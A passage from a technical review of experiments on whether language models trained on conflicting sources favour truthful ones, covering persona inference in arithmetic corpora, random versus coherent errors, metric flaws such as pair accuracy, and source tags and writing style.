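The operators here are more elaborate. Their rules all manipulate digits, and x and y run up to 200. For example, the true meaning of the fourth operator is the first two digits of x + x, and its false meaning is the last digit of x + y plus the first two digits of y. If x is 37 and y is 58, the true answer is 74 and the false one is 5 + 58 = 63. (In the paper's appendix, the fourth operator has the third's number, evidently by mistake.) Joshi and colleagues chose rules that they considered similarly complex and that the network could learn at about the same time. They also repeated the experiment with randomly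 selected operator definitions, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on one set.

To measure the result, they gave the trained network the beginning of a line, such as "G | 37 op4 58 =", and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the true and false answers. They then averaged each probability over the test equations for that operator.

In the clustered corpus, the network gave true answers for G on the fourth operator and false answers for D. These results varied much less between runs than the results for E and F, whose records were mixed. The probability of the false answer fell steadily from D to G.

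The result for D is stronger evidence than the result for G. For the fourth operator, the network was trained on two truthful sources and one dishonest one, so about 63% of the training answers were true. A network that ignored the sources and followed frequency would have favoured the true answer for both D and G, but the actual network did so only for G. The difficulty of the rules can't explain this difference either. The true rule above may well be easier than the false one, since it doesn't use y, but any such advantage would be the same for D and G.

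The result also counts against simple memorisation. The network saw 24 combinations of source and operator and could easily have stored each one separately. The training loss doesn't depend on how it handles D or G on the fourth operator, because those lines never occur. Yet it treated D like C, and G like A and B, which suggests that training leads even a small network to represent sources with the same record in a similar way. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for the first claim of the hypothesis. But G had only two other sources to resemble and D only one, so the evidence for a dishonest persona is only that the network treated D like C.

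### What happened to G in the crossed corpus

Joshi and colleagues found no such clear pattern in the crossed corpus, but the network tended to answer falsely for G, the source with the best record of all. They attribute this to G's similarity to A, its closest neighbour in the training data. Both are truthful on operators 1 and 2, but A is dishonest on operator 4, so the network gives G the false answer too.

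This outcome was more or less built into the grid. A, B and C are each truthful on exactly two of the four operators, so any of them that agrees with G on two of the first three must be dishonest on the fourth. The last section's calculation gave 0.23 instead of 0.5 for the same reason. At least for G, the crossed corpus contains a pattern that points toward dishonesty on the fourth operator, so it doesn't show what a network does when it has no evidence either way.

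The explanation also predicts that the network will answer truthfully for D, the source with the worst record. The sources that agree with D on two of the first three operators are truthful on only one of those three, so they must be truthful on the fourth, and a network that copies D's nearest neighbours should give their truthful answer. Joshi and colleagues discuss only G here, and report that the probabilities varied widely in the crossed corpus. If the network had clearly answered truthfully for D and falsely for G, that would have been good evidence that it uses a source's record even when there are no camps.

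One should also be cautious about G's result because Joshi and colleagues seem to have found their explanation for it after seeing the data. In the 2023 version of their paper, they ran this experiment four times. They reported very high variance in the crossed corpus, with the probability of the true answer close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others, and drew no conclusion about G in particular. For the EMNLP version they ran it ten times, and the remark about G and its neighbour A appears only there. More runs were clearly a good idea, but if each run were equally likely to come out near 0 or near 1, the average would have a standard error of 0.25 after four runs and still 0.16 after ten. The explanation for G is plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

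In the same early observation, the networks often gave one answer for the fourth operator a high probability, rather than giving each answer about one half, and the favored answer changed from run to run. An average near 0.5 in the crossed corpus would therefore be misleading, since all ten networks could still strongly favor one answer or the other. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the individual runs.

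The clustered half of the comparison seems fairly solid for networks of this kind. The ten runs gave consistent results for D and G even though the operator definitions changed. But they all used the same grid of sources and subjects, so they give little evidence on whether the result would hold with, say, 20 sources per camp or a third camp. The crossed half is weaker evidence that the carry-over *requires* a truthful group, because the two corpora also differ in another way. In the clustered corpus, A and B match G exactly on the first three operators, whereas in the crossed corpus no source does. Some of the disorder in the crossed results may come from the missing match rather than the missing group.

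A modified crossed corpus could separate these possibilities. Suppose one source is truthful on operators 1, 2 and 3 and dishonest on 4, and another is dishonest on the first three and truthful on 4. G and D each have an exact match, but no source is truthful throughout. If the network then answers falsely for G and truthfully for D with little variance, it is copying sources with the same record, and the truthful group in the original experiment was one case of this. That would still be inference about groups of sources, as hypothesized. It would also confirm that the network does not favor the group that the experimenter calls truthful.

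### Computing both answers

The third experiment examines how a network gives different answers for D and G. The network might first infer the persona and then compute only the matching answer, or it might compute both answers and then pick one.

Joshi and colleagues fitted two linear probes to the last layer of the network trained on the second experiment's clustered corpus, one to predict the true answer and one to predict the false answer. Because answers can have several digits, each probe predicts only the first digit in which the two answers differ. If the true answer is 23 and the false one is 26, the probes receive the activations at the "2" and have to predict "3" and "6" respectively. As a control, they trained further probes to predict the answer that a different, randomly chosen operator would give. They trained all the probes on 50,000 examples and tested them on held-out equations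 with the fourth operator.

| Probe accuracy on the fourth operator | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.66% | 91.88% | 97.84% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 47.82% | 45.36% | 45.29% | 46.33% |
| False answer | 96.38% | 94.73% | 90.78% | 79.33% |
| Control for the false answer | 24.58% | 25.03% | 24.98% | 23.91% |

Both answers are easy to read from the activations, whichever source starts the line. For D, which the network continues with false answers, the probe still finds the true answer 92.66% of the time, against 47.82% for the control. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes and stores both answers and then "picks" one according to the persona. They add that this might help explain why fine-tuning can make models more truthful, because it would only have to change which answer the model gives, without teaching it a new one. The experiment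 is in the main text of the 2023 version and, with the same numbers, in an appendix of the EMNLP version.

This result is less surprising given how the corpus was built. Every source sometimes breaks its rule, so the best prediction for any line gives some probability to both answers, such as 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other. The network calculates these probabilities directly from its last layer, so that layer has to contain information about both answers. If each source always followed one rule, the network would not have this reason to keep the unused answer, and finding both answers would be much better evidence for "compute both, then pick".

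The control probes are right between 24% and 48% of the time, whereas random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. They can evidently predict many of the digits from the operands, or from some digits being more common than others. How well they can do this depends on the rule, and the control rules belong to other operators. If the fourth operator's rules are easier to derive from x and y, its probes might be computing part of the answer themselves. A network trained on the same corpus without the fourth operator would make a closer comparison, because the target digits would stay the same.

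The table also shows that the source matters somewhat. The false answer becomes harder to find as the sources become more truthful, from 96.38% for D to 79.33% for G, and the true answer is easiest to find for G. This pattern might well appear if the network has already begun to favour one answer by the last layer. Fitting the same probes to earlier layers could show whether both answers are equally easy to find before the source makes a difference.

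Even then, the probes would show only that the information is present. To find out whether the network's answers depend on a persona, an experimenter could run the network on a line from D, replace its activations at the source tag with those from the same line under G, and check whether the answer changes from false to true. Swapping in A's activations should then have the same effect.

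## Writing the false statements

In the corpus of Joshi and colleagues, a dishonest source nearly always makes the same mistake. Other falsehoods are less regular. A misconception may recur on thousands of web pages, while a slip in a calculation may appear only once. An experimenter can imitate slips with random errors and misconceptions with a coherent false rule. The experimenter can also vary the wrong answer from problem to problem in a way the model could learn, for example according to a digit in the question.

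Krestnikov compared these options in a corpus where correct and wrong solutions have the same format, are equally frequent, and carry no sign of who wrote them. The experiments therefore test ease of prediction, one of the rivals to the persona hypothesis, rather than the hypothesis itself. They measure whether training alone favours the correct answer.

The first version of the paper reported a strong preference for correct answers over random errors and proposed that training favours whichever set of answers compresses better. The current version withdraws several claims because the original measure of preference gives high scores to models with no preference.

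### Five thousand contradictory problems

A program generates 5,000 mathematics problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 |
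| Random error | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 |
| Coherent false rule | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 5 | 6x + 5 − 4x = 2x + 5 |

The random error changes the result of one step unpredictably. The false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, leaves the second term in the bracket unmultiplied in every problem of this type. Each corpus contains either random errors or coherent ones, but not both.

Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters from scratch, usually four times per condition. Each run lasted 5,000 steps of 32 windows of 256 characters, or about 41 million characters in total. If the example above is typical in length, the models went through the corpus roughly 30 times, so they had a good chance to memorise individual errors.

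In a second version of the corpus, called the standard corpus below, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

### Winning every comparison without a preference

The first version of the paper relied on pair accuracy, the share of problems for which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a particular wrong one. This measure does not work as a test of preference when errors can take many forms, although it seems like a natural one, with 50% as the chance level.

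A model that merely copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, because half of the solutions are correct. If an error can take N equally likely forms and the model can't predict which will appear, it gives each form a probability of 0.5/N.

| Possible errors (N) | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | All wrong answers together | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% (a tie) |
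| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100% |

With two or more possible errors, the correct answer is more probable than each wrong one, even though the model assigns wrong answers half the total probability. High pair accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model gives true answers more total probability than false ones. Replacing one false rule with random errors would raise pair accuracy even if the total probability of correct answers stayed the same.

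Two earlier papers describe related effects. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. This splitting can make a correct answer lose to a wrong one, whereas in Krestnikov's corpus the wrong answers split. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) is a closer precedent. It found that neural networks trained on data with many wrong labels still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any single wrong one. Performance suffered when one wrong label became about as common as the correct one, as happens with a coherent false rule.

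The current version of Krestnikov's paper replaces pair accuracy, wherever possible, with the correct share:

$$\text{correct share} = \frac{p(\text{correct answer})}{p(\text{correct answer}) + \sum_i p(\text{wrong answer}_i)}.$$

The sum covers every wrong answer the generator could produce for the problem. The paper calls this the aggregate share or family share. A model that copies frequencies scores 50% for any N, so 50% is the chance level.

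It is also the value that training pushes towards. Suppose the model gives the wrong answers a total probability of $q$, spread evenly over N forms. Its average loss on the answer is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{q}{N} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log q + \tfrac{1}{2}\log N.$$

Random errors add to the loss, because the last term grows with N. But that term doesn't depend on $q$, so the model can't reduce it by expecting fewer errors. The loss is lowest at $q = 0.5$ however many forms the errors take. If the share ends up above 50%, the model must have stopped short of this minimum in a way that favours the correct answer, for instance by learning the correct procedure more thoroughly than the pattern of errors.

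### Random errors

The two measures give very different pictures of the same models when the corpus contains random errors.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |

At 86 million parameters, the model still favours the correct answer, but by 9 percentage points over chance instead of 37. The smaller models score well below 50%, even though they win most of their comparisons.

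The smaller models can have a low correct share without preferring errors. A model that is bad at arithmetic gives some probability to numbers near the correct one, and many of those numbers are on the list of possible errors. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained control models on a corpus without false solutions, where the correct share should ideally be 100%. On a set of problems with 18 listed wrong answers, it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million, so a low share in the smallest model mostly reflects poor arithmetic.

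The paper therefore claims a preference at 86 million parameters but not at smaller sizes. In the standard corpus, the share is 59.4% at 86 million, which supports the claim, and it is already 57.6% at 12 million.

A third set of experiments, which tested models on problems they had not seen in training, makes the finding look less robust. It counted only problems whose correct and wrong answers have the same length. The share was 45.5% at 86 million parameters. It clearly exceeded 50% only in two larger models with the newer Qwen3 architecture, reaching 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 architecture scored 52.3% in one run and 50.1% in another. Weak arithmetic may explain part of the low score at 86 million, since the control model of that size reached only 91.0% on these problems. Still, whether a model shows the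 preference seems to depend on the task and architecture as well as size.

The correct share could also be biased in the other direction, because it ignores any probability that a model gives to strings outside the list. A model that expects errors half the time, but puts about 30% of that probability on errors that the generator never makes, would have a share of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.35), or 59%. That is a lot of misplaced probability for a model that has gone through the corpus so often, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The control models can't rule out this bias, because their clean corpus contains no errors to learn from. A model's total probability on all the listed answers would be more informative.

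Asking the models to write out solutions doesn't avoid the measurement problem either. With random errors in the corpus, the 86-million-parameter models solved 79.5% of differentiation problems, 70.4% of factoring problems and 61.0% of equations, but none of the multi-step arithmetic. With coherent errors, the first three figures were 56.5%, 38.3% and 45.7%. Some of this gap should appear even without any bias toward the truth, because the models always wrote the most probable next character. A model that matched the corpus frequencies perfectly would therefore always write the correct answer when errors are scattered, but if there is only one wrong answer, it would be as probable as the correct one.

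### One coherent false rule

A coherent false rule gives each problem only one possible wrong answer, so 50% is the correct chance level for both pair accuracy and the correct share. On the main corpus, the correct share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across the four model sizes.

This slight preference for the falsehood is mostly due to length. A solution's probability is the product of its characters' probabilities, so shorter solutions tend to score higher, and the false solutions were on average 0.58 characters shorter. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%, compared with 49.3% to 49.9% for such problems on the standard corpus. The models had no clear preference between a true rule and an equally regular false one, as one would expect if nothing in the corpus identifies the true rule.

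A separate experiment with a single false rule was an exception. The correct share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million, and it exceeded 50% at both sizes in between. Solution lengths were almost identical, so they can't explain the result. The false rule may have been harder to learn than the true one. A consistent rule can still require an extra step of calculation, and larger models would presumably have less trouble with that step, which fits the decline with size. Joshi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing true and false operators of similar difficulty. Krestnikov's exception suggests that experimenters should also test the difficulty by training a model on each rule alone and comparing how quickly it learns them.

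A model might be less likely to favor a coherent falsehood if it conflicted with the rest of the corpus. Krestnikov tested this with problems in which a later step, from a different area of mathematics, depends on the result of an earlier one and so provides a check. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million. Cross-checks therefore seem to favor the correct answer, but Krestnikov reports only pair accuracy for this condition and declines to interpret the drop with model size.

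### Two claims that did not survive

The compression hypothesis also predicts that the number of false rules matters. A short description of a contradictory corpus would contain both sets of rules, a label for each solution identifying its set, and whatever the rules leave undetermined. With one false rule, the two halves of the corpus take about the same number of bits to describe. With N false rules assigned to problems at random, each wrong solution needs an extra $\log_2 N$ bits to identify its rule, which is 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. The false half then takes more bits to describe, so the first version of the paper predicted that the preference for truth would return.

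It seemed to do so. At 3.5 million parameters, pair accuracy jumped from 47% with one false rule to 78% with two, and reached 88% with ten. The first version called this its most revealing result about the mechanism. However, a jump between one rule and two is exactly what a model that copies frequencies would produce. The correct share tells a different story:

| False rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
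|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 47.9% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 38.7% |

The second rule made no difference, and further rules lowered the share. The decline may be partly due to the small model's weak arithmetic, since its mistakes are more likely to match a listed wrong answer when the list is longer.

A related experiment lengthened the description of the false system in four stages, labelled 1, 4, 16 and 64, where stage 1 is the single-rule exception described above. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share falls slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%, when measured against all possible errors. When measured only against the wrong answer that the corpus contained, its share rises from 55.6% to 71.8%, as the compression hypothesis predicts. But this second comparison has the same flaw as pair accuracy, because a model that copies frequencies and can't predict which of N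 errors will appear would score N/(N + 1), or 80% with four possible errors.

Krestnikov now treats both experiments as negative results. The loss calculation above suggests that they failed because the extra bits raise the model's loss without leading it to predict fewer errors.

The paper also estimates compressibility directly by running the gzip file compressor on the correct and the wrong solutions. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher when the gap in compressibility was larger, with a correlation of 0.67. But the correlation falls just short of statistical significance, and for the multi-rule conditions its sign reverses if one uses the correct share instead. Compression could explain the contrast between random and coherent errors, but the experiments don't show that it does.

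### Wrong answers that follow a learnable pattern

The multi-rule experiment assigned false rules at random, so no model could learn which rule would apply to a new problem. Krestnikov's next experiment made that choice learnable. Each false answer to a multiplication problem is the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, and a digit in the problem determines which one. For example, if the last digit of the second number decides, and 7 means "add 4", then 23 × 17 comes out as 395 instead of 391, and every other multiplication by a number ending in 7 is also off by 4. Someone who saw only a few of these answers might take them for random errors, but a model can learn which number goes with each digit.

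On new problems, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters had a correct share of about 43% to 45%, compared with 56.8% for random errors at 418 million parameters. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn, the share rose to about 50%. The correct share therefore appears to fall when a model can predict the falsehood, even though the falsehood is no more common.

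The models had evidently learned the pattern only in part, which complicates the conclusion that they shifted towards the falsehood. Another measurement compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer that the pattern selects. The correct answer's share was about 65% in most of these models. It would be 50% in a model that had fully learned the pattern and copied frequencies, and about 91% in one that had learned nothing about the pattern.

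The two measurements together give a rough idea of where the probability went. (The calculation treats averages as if they described a single typical problem.)

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer selected by the pattern | All other listed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern fully learned, frequencies copied | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Pattern not learned, frequencies copied | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Models with a learnable pattern | 44% | 24% | 32% |

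The correct answer is still almost twice as probable as the selected falsehood. The missing six points could have gone to that falsehood, but the model could also be less confident about the product itself. A model that is less sure of 23 × 17 would spread more probability over nearby numbers, and the correct answer's share would fall below 50% even if the model did not favor the false system.

Krestnikov leaves this question open. Control models trained only on correct solutions had shares of 96.4% to 99.0% at 1.12 billion parameters and above, so models of this size can learn the multiplication well. But half of the solutions in the mixed corpora were wrong. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, so the models trained on them may differ in skill.

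The list of possible errors can separate the two explanations. It has about 17 wrong answers per problem, of which the table can produce at most ten. If the correct answer loses probability to the selected falsehood, the model has shifted towards the false system. If the probability goes instead to answers the table can't produce, the model is probably just worse at multiplication. A fair test would need the same problems in both corpora.

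### When the falsehood is more common

When the false solutions follow a coherent rule, the relative frequency of correct and false solutions quickly determines which answer the model prefers. Krestnikov trained the smallest model on standard corpora with different proportions of correct and false solutions.

| Correct / false solutions | Pairs in which the model favours the falsehood |
|---|---|
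| 50 / 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 / 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 / 70 | 85.3% |
| 20 / 80 | 90.4% |

Each problem has only one wrong answer, so the form the errors take doesn't distort these figures. But pair accuracy measures how often the model rates the falsehood as more probable than the truth, not how much more probable. At 40/60, a model that copied frequencies perfectly would give the falsehood 0.6 and the truth 0.4, and so would prefer the falsehood in every pair. A result of 72% therefore probably means that the model's estimates vary from problem to problem and sometimes favor the correct answer, not that the model exaggerates the majority view. The experiment also covers only one model size, 3.5 million parameters, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would resist a false majority better.

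Random errors have much less effect at the same proportions. Even with nine wrong solutions for every correct one, the small model favoured the correct answer in 59.9% of pairs. The first version of the paper took results like this as evidence of a preference for correct answers that could withstand a large majority of errors. But a model that simply copied the frequencies in its training data could produce much the same pattern. When 20% of solutions are correct, the correct answer is more common than any single error if there are more than four equally likely errors. When 10% are correct, there must be more than nine.

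A better test varies the number of random errors per problem and measures the share of correct answers. This was done with 86-million-parameter models, with two runs per condition.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share if the model copied frequencies | Correct share | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

The larger model seems to discount random errors somewhat, although its pair accuracy falls as errors are added, which looks like a weakening preference. The correct share also falls, but its lead over the frequency of correct solutions grows from 6 to 16 percentage points. On problems with solutions of equal length, the lead grows less, from 7 to 11 points. The model is still far from ignoring the errors, since with four errors per correct solution it gives the wrong answers 64% of the probability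 in total.

### Substitutions in Wikipedia

Most facts don't follow exact rules the way mathematics does. To test whether the contrast between random and coherent errors extends to ordinary prose, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced the names, dates and numbers in half of the training text. Random substitution picks a new replacement of the same type each time, so a paragraph on French history might mention Kumamoto. Coherent substitution uses one mapping throughout, for example always turning France into Japan and Paris into Tokyo.

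With coherent substitution, pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%. Each paragraph has only one false version, so these values can be compared with 50%, and they agree with the mathematical result. The models were about as likely to favor a consistently altered set of facts as the real one.

Random substitution gave pair accuracies of about 70%, which the first version of the paper presented as a replication of the preference for truth. But a paragraph with several names has far too many possible false versions to list, so a model that copied frequencies would score close to 100%. The current version reports the accuracies without interpreting them.

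Krestnikov then tried to calculate the correct share on paragraphs with a single name, where the possible replacements (2,764 on average) can be listed. Even control models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct name a share of only 1.7% to 5.6%, because the small probabilities of thousands of wrong names added up to far more than the probability of the correct one. A measure that is this low for models with no false training data can't detect a preference in other models. It might become usable with larger models that know the facts better. For now, the only evidence for a preference over random errors comes from mathematics.

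### Consistent liars and careless ones

Researchers running a persona experiment have to choose what the dishonest sources write, and Krestnikov's results show that this choice matters. Joshi and colleagues used sources that lie consistently, while Ravfogel and colleagues used sources that make random errors. If the two studies reach different conclusions about how models treat falsehoods, this difference could be the reason.

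The incentive to identify the source is the same whether a question has one possible false answer or many. Suppose half the sources are right 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. With one false answer, knowing the kind of source reduces the uncertainty about the next answer from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits. With 20 equally likely false answers, the uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 3.16 bits to an average of 2.63.

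However, the model should use this knowledge differently for each kind of source. If it recognises a consistent liar, it should switch to the false rule's answer. A careless source gives it no particular answer to switch to, so the best it can do is become less certain. An experimenter who looks only for confident false answers would miss this loss of certainty.

Pair accuracy would also miss the difference between a truthful source and a careless one that spreads its mistakes over many errors. Suppose the careless source is right 10% of the time and divides the rest evenly among 20 errors, so that each appears 4.5% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly still ranks the correct answer above each error, so pair accuracy is 100% for both sources. The correct share is 10% for the careless source and 90% for the truthful one. An experimenter who used pair accuracy might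 conclude that the model doesn't distinguish between the sources, or that it favors the truth regardless of source.

The choice also determines which held-out subjects an experimenter can use. A model can give a consistent liar's answer on a held-out subject only if other sources in the training data use the false rule for that subject. In the arithmetic corpus, most examples of the fourth operator's false rule came from source C, and the rest came from occasional errors by A and B. If only sources that never err had covered that operator, the network would have had no false rule to apply. With careless sources, the model can treat a source as unreliable even on a subject that only error-free sources have covered, because it only has to give the correct answer a lower probability.

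A persona experiment would therefore ideally test both consistent lies and careless errors, using the same grid of sources and subjects. If a model carries over the records of consistent liars across subjects but not those of careless sources, it has probably learned which sources share a false rule rather than that some sources are generally unreliable. A useful third condition would include sources whose mistakes vary but follow a pattern the model can learn to predict. Krestnikov's corpus can't show how a model would treat such a source, because nothing in it links wrong solutions by the same author.

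## Marking the source: tags and writing style

To test whether a model relies more on some sources than others, an experimenter has to mark the sources in a way the model can detect.

| Mark | What a pretrained model already associates with it | What it means if the model prefers one source |
|---|---|---|
| Random tag | Nothing | The model learned the tag's record from the experiment's own data |
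| Name of an invented publication | Possibly something, since a name can suggest a subject | The same, unless the name itself made a difference |
| Writing style | A great deal | Earlier training favours the style, or text in that style is easier to learn from |

The source tokens in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic corpus are also arbitrary tags, but there the tag appears in the test prompt, and the experiment measures whether the network can continue as that source would. In most of the experiments below, the mark appears only in the training text. Since the test question is unmarked, these experiments measure which source's statements the model has absorbed, meaning that it treats them as true when it answers related questions. Researchers often call this trust.

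### Two stages of tagged definitions

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, on text about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings, called aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag (a random six-character string), an alias and a name. Separate texts contained questions and answers about the people behind the aliases, covering their gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality.

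The table follows four people through the experiment. The strings "tkrvme" and "bwoqzu" stand for the two tags.

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 definition | tkrvme xyz Cleopatra | bwoqzu abc Socrates |
| Stage 1 question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | What was the nationality of abc? United Kingdom |
| Stage 2 definition | tkrvme bgn Darwin | bwoqzu qwe Curie |
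| Stage 2 questions | None | None |
| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer that fits the definition | Scientist | Scientist |

The first stage defines 1,000 people under each tag. Definitions always fit the answers under the reliable tag and never do under the unreliable one. A model that connects xyz with Cleopatra through a reliable definition can therefore predict that xyz was a queen. The second stage contains only definitions, for 320 new people under each tag.

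The second stage doesn't reward the model for treating the tags differently, and the model learns to predict the definitions equally well under both. But when asked about the new aliases afterwards, it more often gives answers that fit the definition if that definition had the reliable tag. The difference is small on ordinary questions but consistent across 20 runs, each with newly drawn tags and aliases. Because the tags are random strings, the difference must come from the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, since ordinary training on one set of texts changed how much the model learned from the next.

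The gap between the two tags is wider when the question asks directly for the name behind an alias. On this test, though, the model did best on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before the second stage. Compared with this natural baseline, it did worse with the reliable tag and much worse with the unreliable one. At least on this question, the result looks more like learned distrust than learned trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain it. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the model did best with the reliable tag, so the order of training may matter.

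### What strengthens or weakens the effect

In another version, definitions with the reliable tag are correct for only a fraction of the people in the first stage, and definitions with the unreliable tag are wrong for the same fraction. As this fraction grows, so does the difference in how much the model absorbs definitions with each tag. At one half, the tag carries no information and has no effect. At 95%, the model absorbs wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the first-stage questions contradict the wrong ones and support the correct ones, so the tag's overall record outweighs the evidence about the individual case. A model that behaved this way on real text would pick up the occasional errors of a generally accurate source.

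The effect appears reliably only if the name comes last in the definition. If the alias comes last, the model does poorly on direct questions about what the alias stands for, and the tags make no difference on those questions. This fits the reversal curse, an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". An experimenter who put the name first could wrongly conclude that models ignore source tags, when the model had failed to learn anything usable from either source.

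**Model size.** Among Pythia models, the effect becomes noticeable at one billion parameters and grows from there. This is unsurprising, because the experiment only works if the model has learned enough facts about Socrates for "United Kingdom" to be inconsistent with them. The effect also appears in larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama-2-7B. The paper lists T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as a further replication, but the results in its appendix are much less clear. Accuracy falls during training on one dataset in a way the researchers can't interpret, and the effect seems to be absent on a dataset about books and films when they train the model in two stages.

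### Three explanations and a smaller test

The effect is probably explained only in part, at most, by the model learning that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't". If it had learned these meanings, it would have little reason to connect qwe with Curie after reading that qwe isn't Curie. Krasheninnikov (2024), in a short summary of the paper, objects that this doesn't explain why the model would change how it *updates* on new text, instead of just using the meanings when a tag is in front of it. To test the idea, the team skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better on direct questions about the alias, but not on questions about attributes such as nationality.

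The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store all the definitions but learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. If it did this by checking the tag, its activations during a question about an alias should contain information about which tag had introduced that alias. The researchers trained a linear probe to find this information, but it did no better than chance with the standard word order, in which the effect is present. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, but it makes this version of the explanation unlikely.

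The failed probe is also relevant to the persona hypothesis that models represent the persona in their activations. The model seems to have used the source during training but kept no accessible record of it. A model could therefore favour reliable sources when it learns without representing, when it answers, which source said what. In a variant where the definition comes right before the question, the model does learn to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, which is closer to the inference from context that the persona hypothesis describes.

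Krasheninnikov and colleagues seem to favour the third explanation, which they call gradient alignment. A gradient shows how the parameters would have to change to predict a given text better. If the gradients of a definition and of the matching questions point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage alone, the gradients were more closely aligned for new definitions with the reliable tag, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. But the squared distance between the gradients showed no such pattern, perhaps because the gradients for the reliable tag were also longer. Larger training batches should weaken the tendency towards alignment. They did weaken the effect, but they also made the model worse at everything else. The alignment seems real, but its cause is unclear.

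All of these results depend on what the model learned in pretraining, so the team also trained a small transformer from scratch. Each alias stands for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asks whether that number appears in a list of eight. If xyz is 42, the answer for the list 2, 31, 95, 42, 8, 27, 6, 74 is yes. Over 50 runs the model again absorbed more from the reliable tag, by a small but statistically clear margin, so prior knowledge of language isn't necessary. The result depended on how many questions there were, though. With 12 training questions per alias, the definitions helped. With more, the model could work out the numbers from the questions alone, its accuracy on new questions rose to about 99%, and the definitions made no difference in either stage. A source's record apparently matters only if the model needs the source to predict something else. (The effect also appeared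 in an image-recognition network, with a pattern of pixels as the tag.)

### TechNews and BusinessNews

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with named publications. They invented 60 chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on two conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unattributed demonstrations that agreed with one of the two publications. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

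| Share of demonstrations that agreed with TechNews | Share of new chatbots for which the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Each publication had made one claim about each chatbot in the test, so the model couldn't choose by frequency and had to rely on how accurate the publications had been about other chatbots. The figure of 92% at a reliability of 75% also shows that the model mostly chose the more accurate publication, rather than choosing each in proportion to its past accuracy.

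The design has a gap because TechNews was never the less reliable publication. A model might well prefer a publication with that name for a question about chatbots, even without evidence that it is reliable. When the record was uninformative, the model preferred TechNews 60% of the time. This preference is too small to explain the 92% or more in the other conditions, but swapping the names would have ruled it out as a factor. Random tags that change from run to run avoid this problem.

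### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Real text is seldom labeled as reliable or unreliable, but its style may give a hint. In *Formality is Favored*, Li and colleagues tested whether pretrained models prefer one style to another when the facts conflict. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two sets of facts, which differed on birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. To compare newspapers with novels, for example, they wrote one set into five newspaper-style biographies and the other into five novel-style ones, then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on all of them. The preference score is the percentage of test statements for which the model gives the newspaper's version a higher probability than the novel's, with 50% expected by chance.

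| Comparison | Score for the first style | Birth date only | Average of the other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
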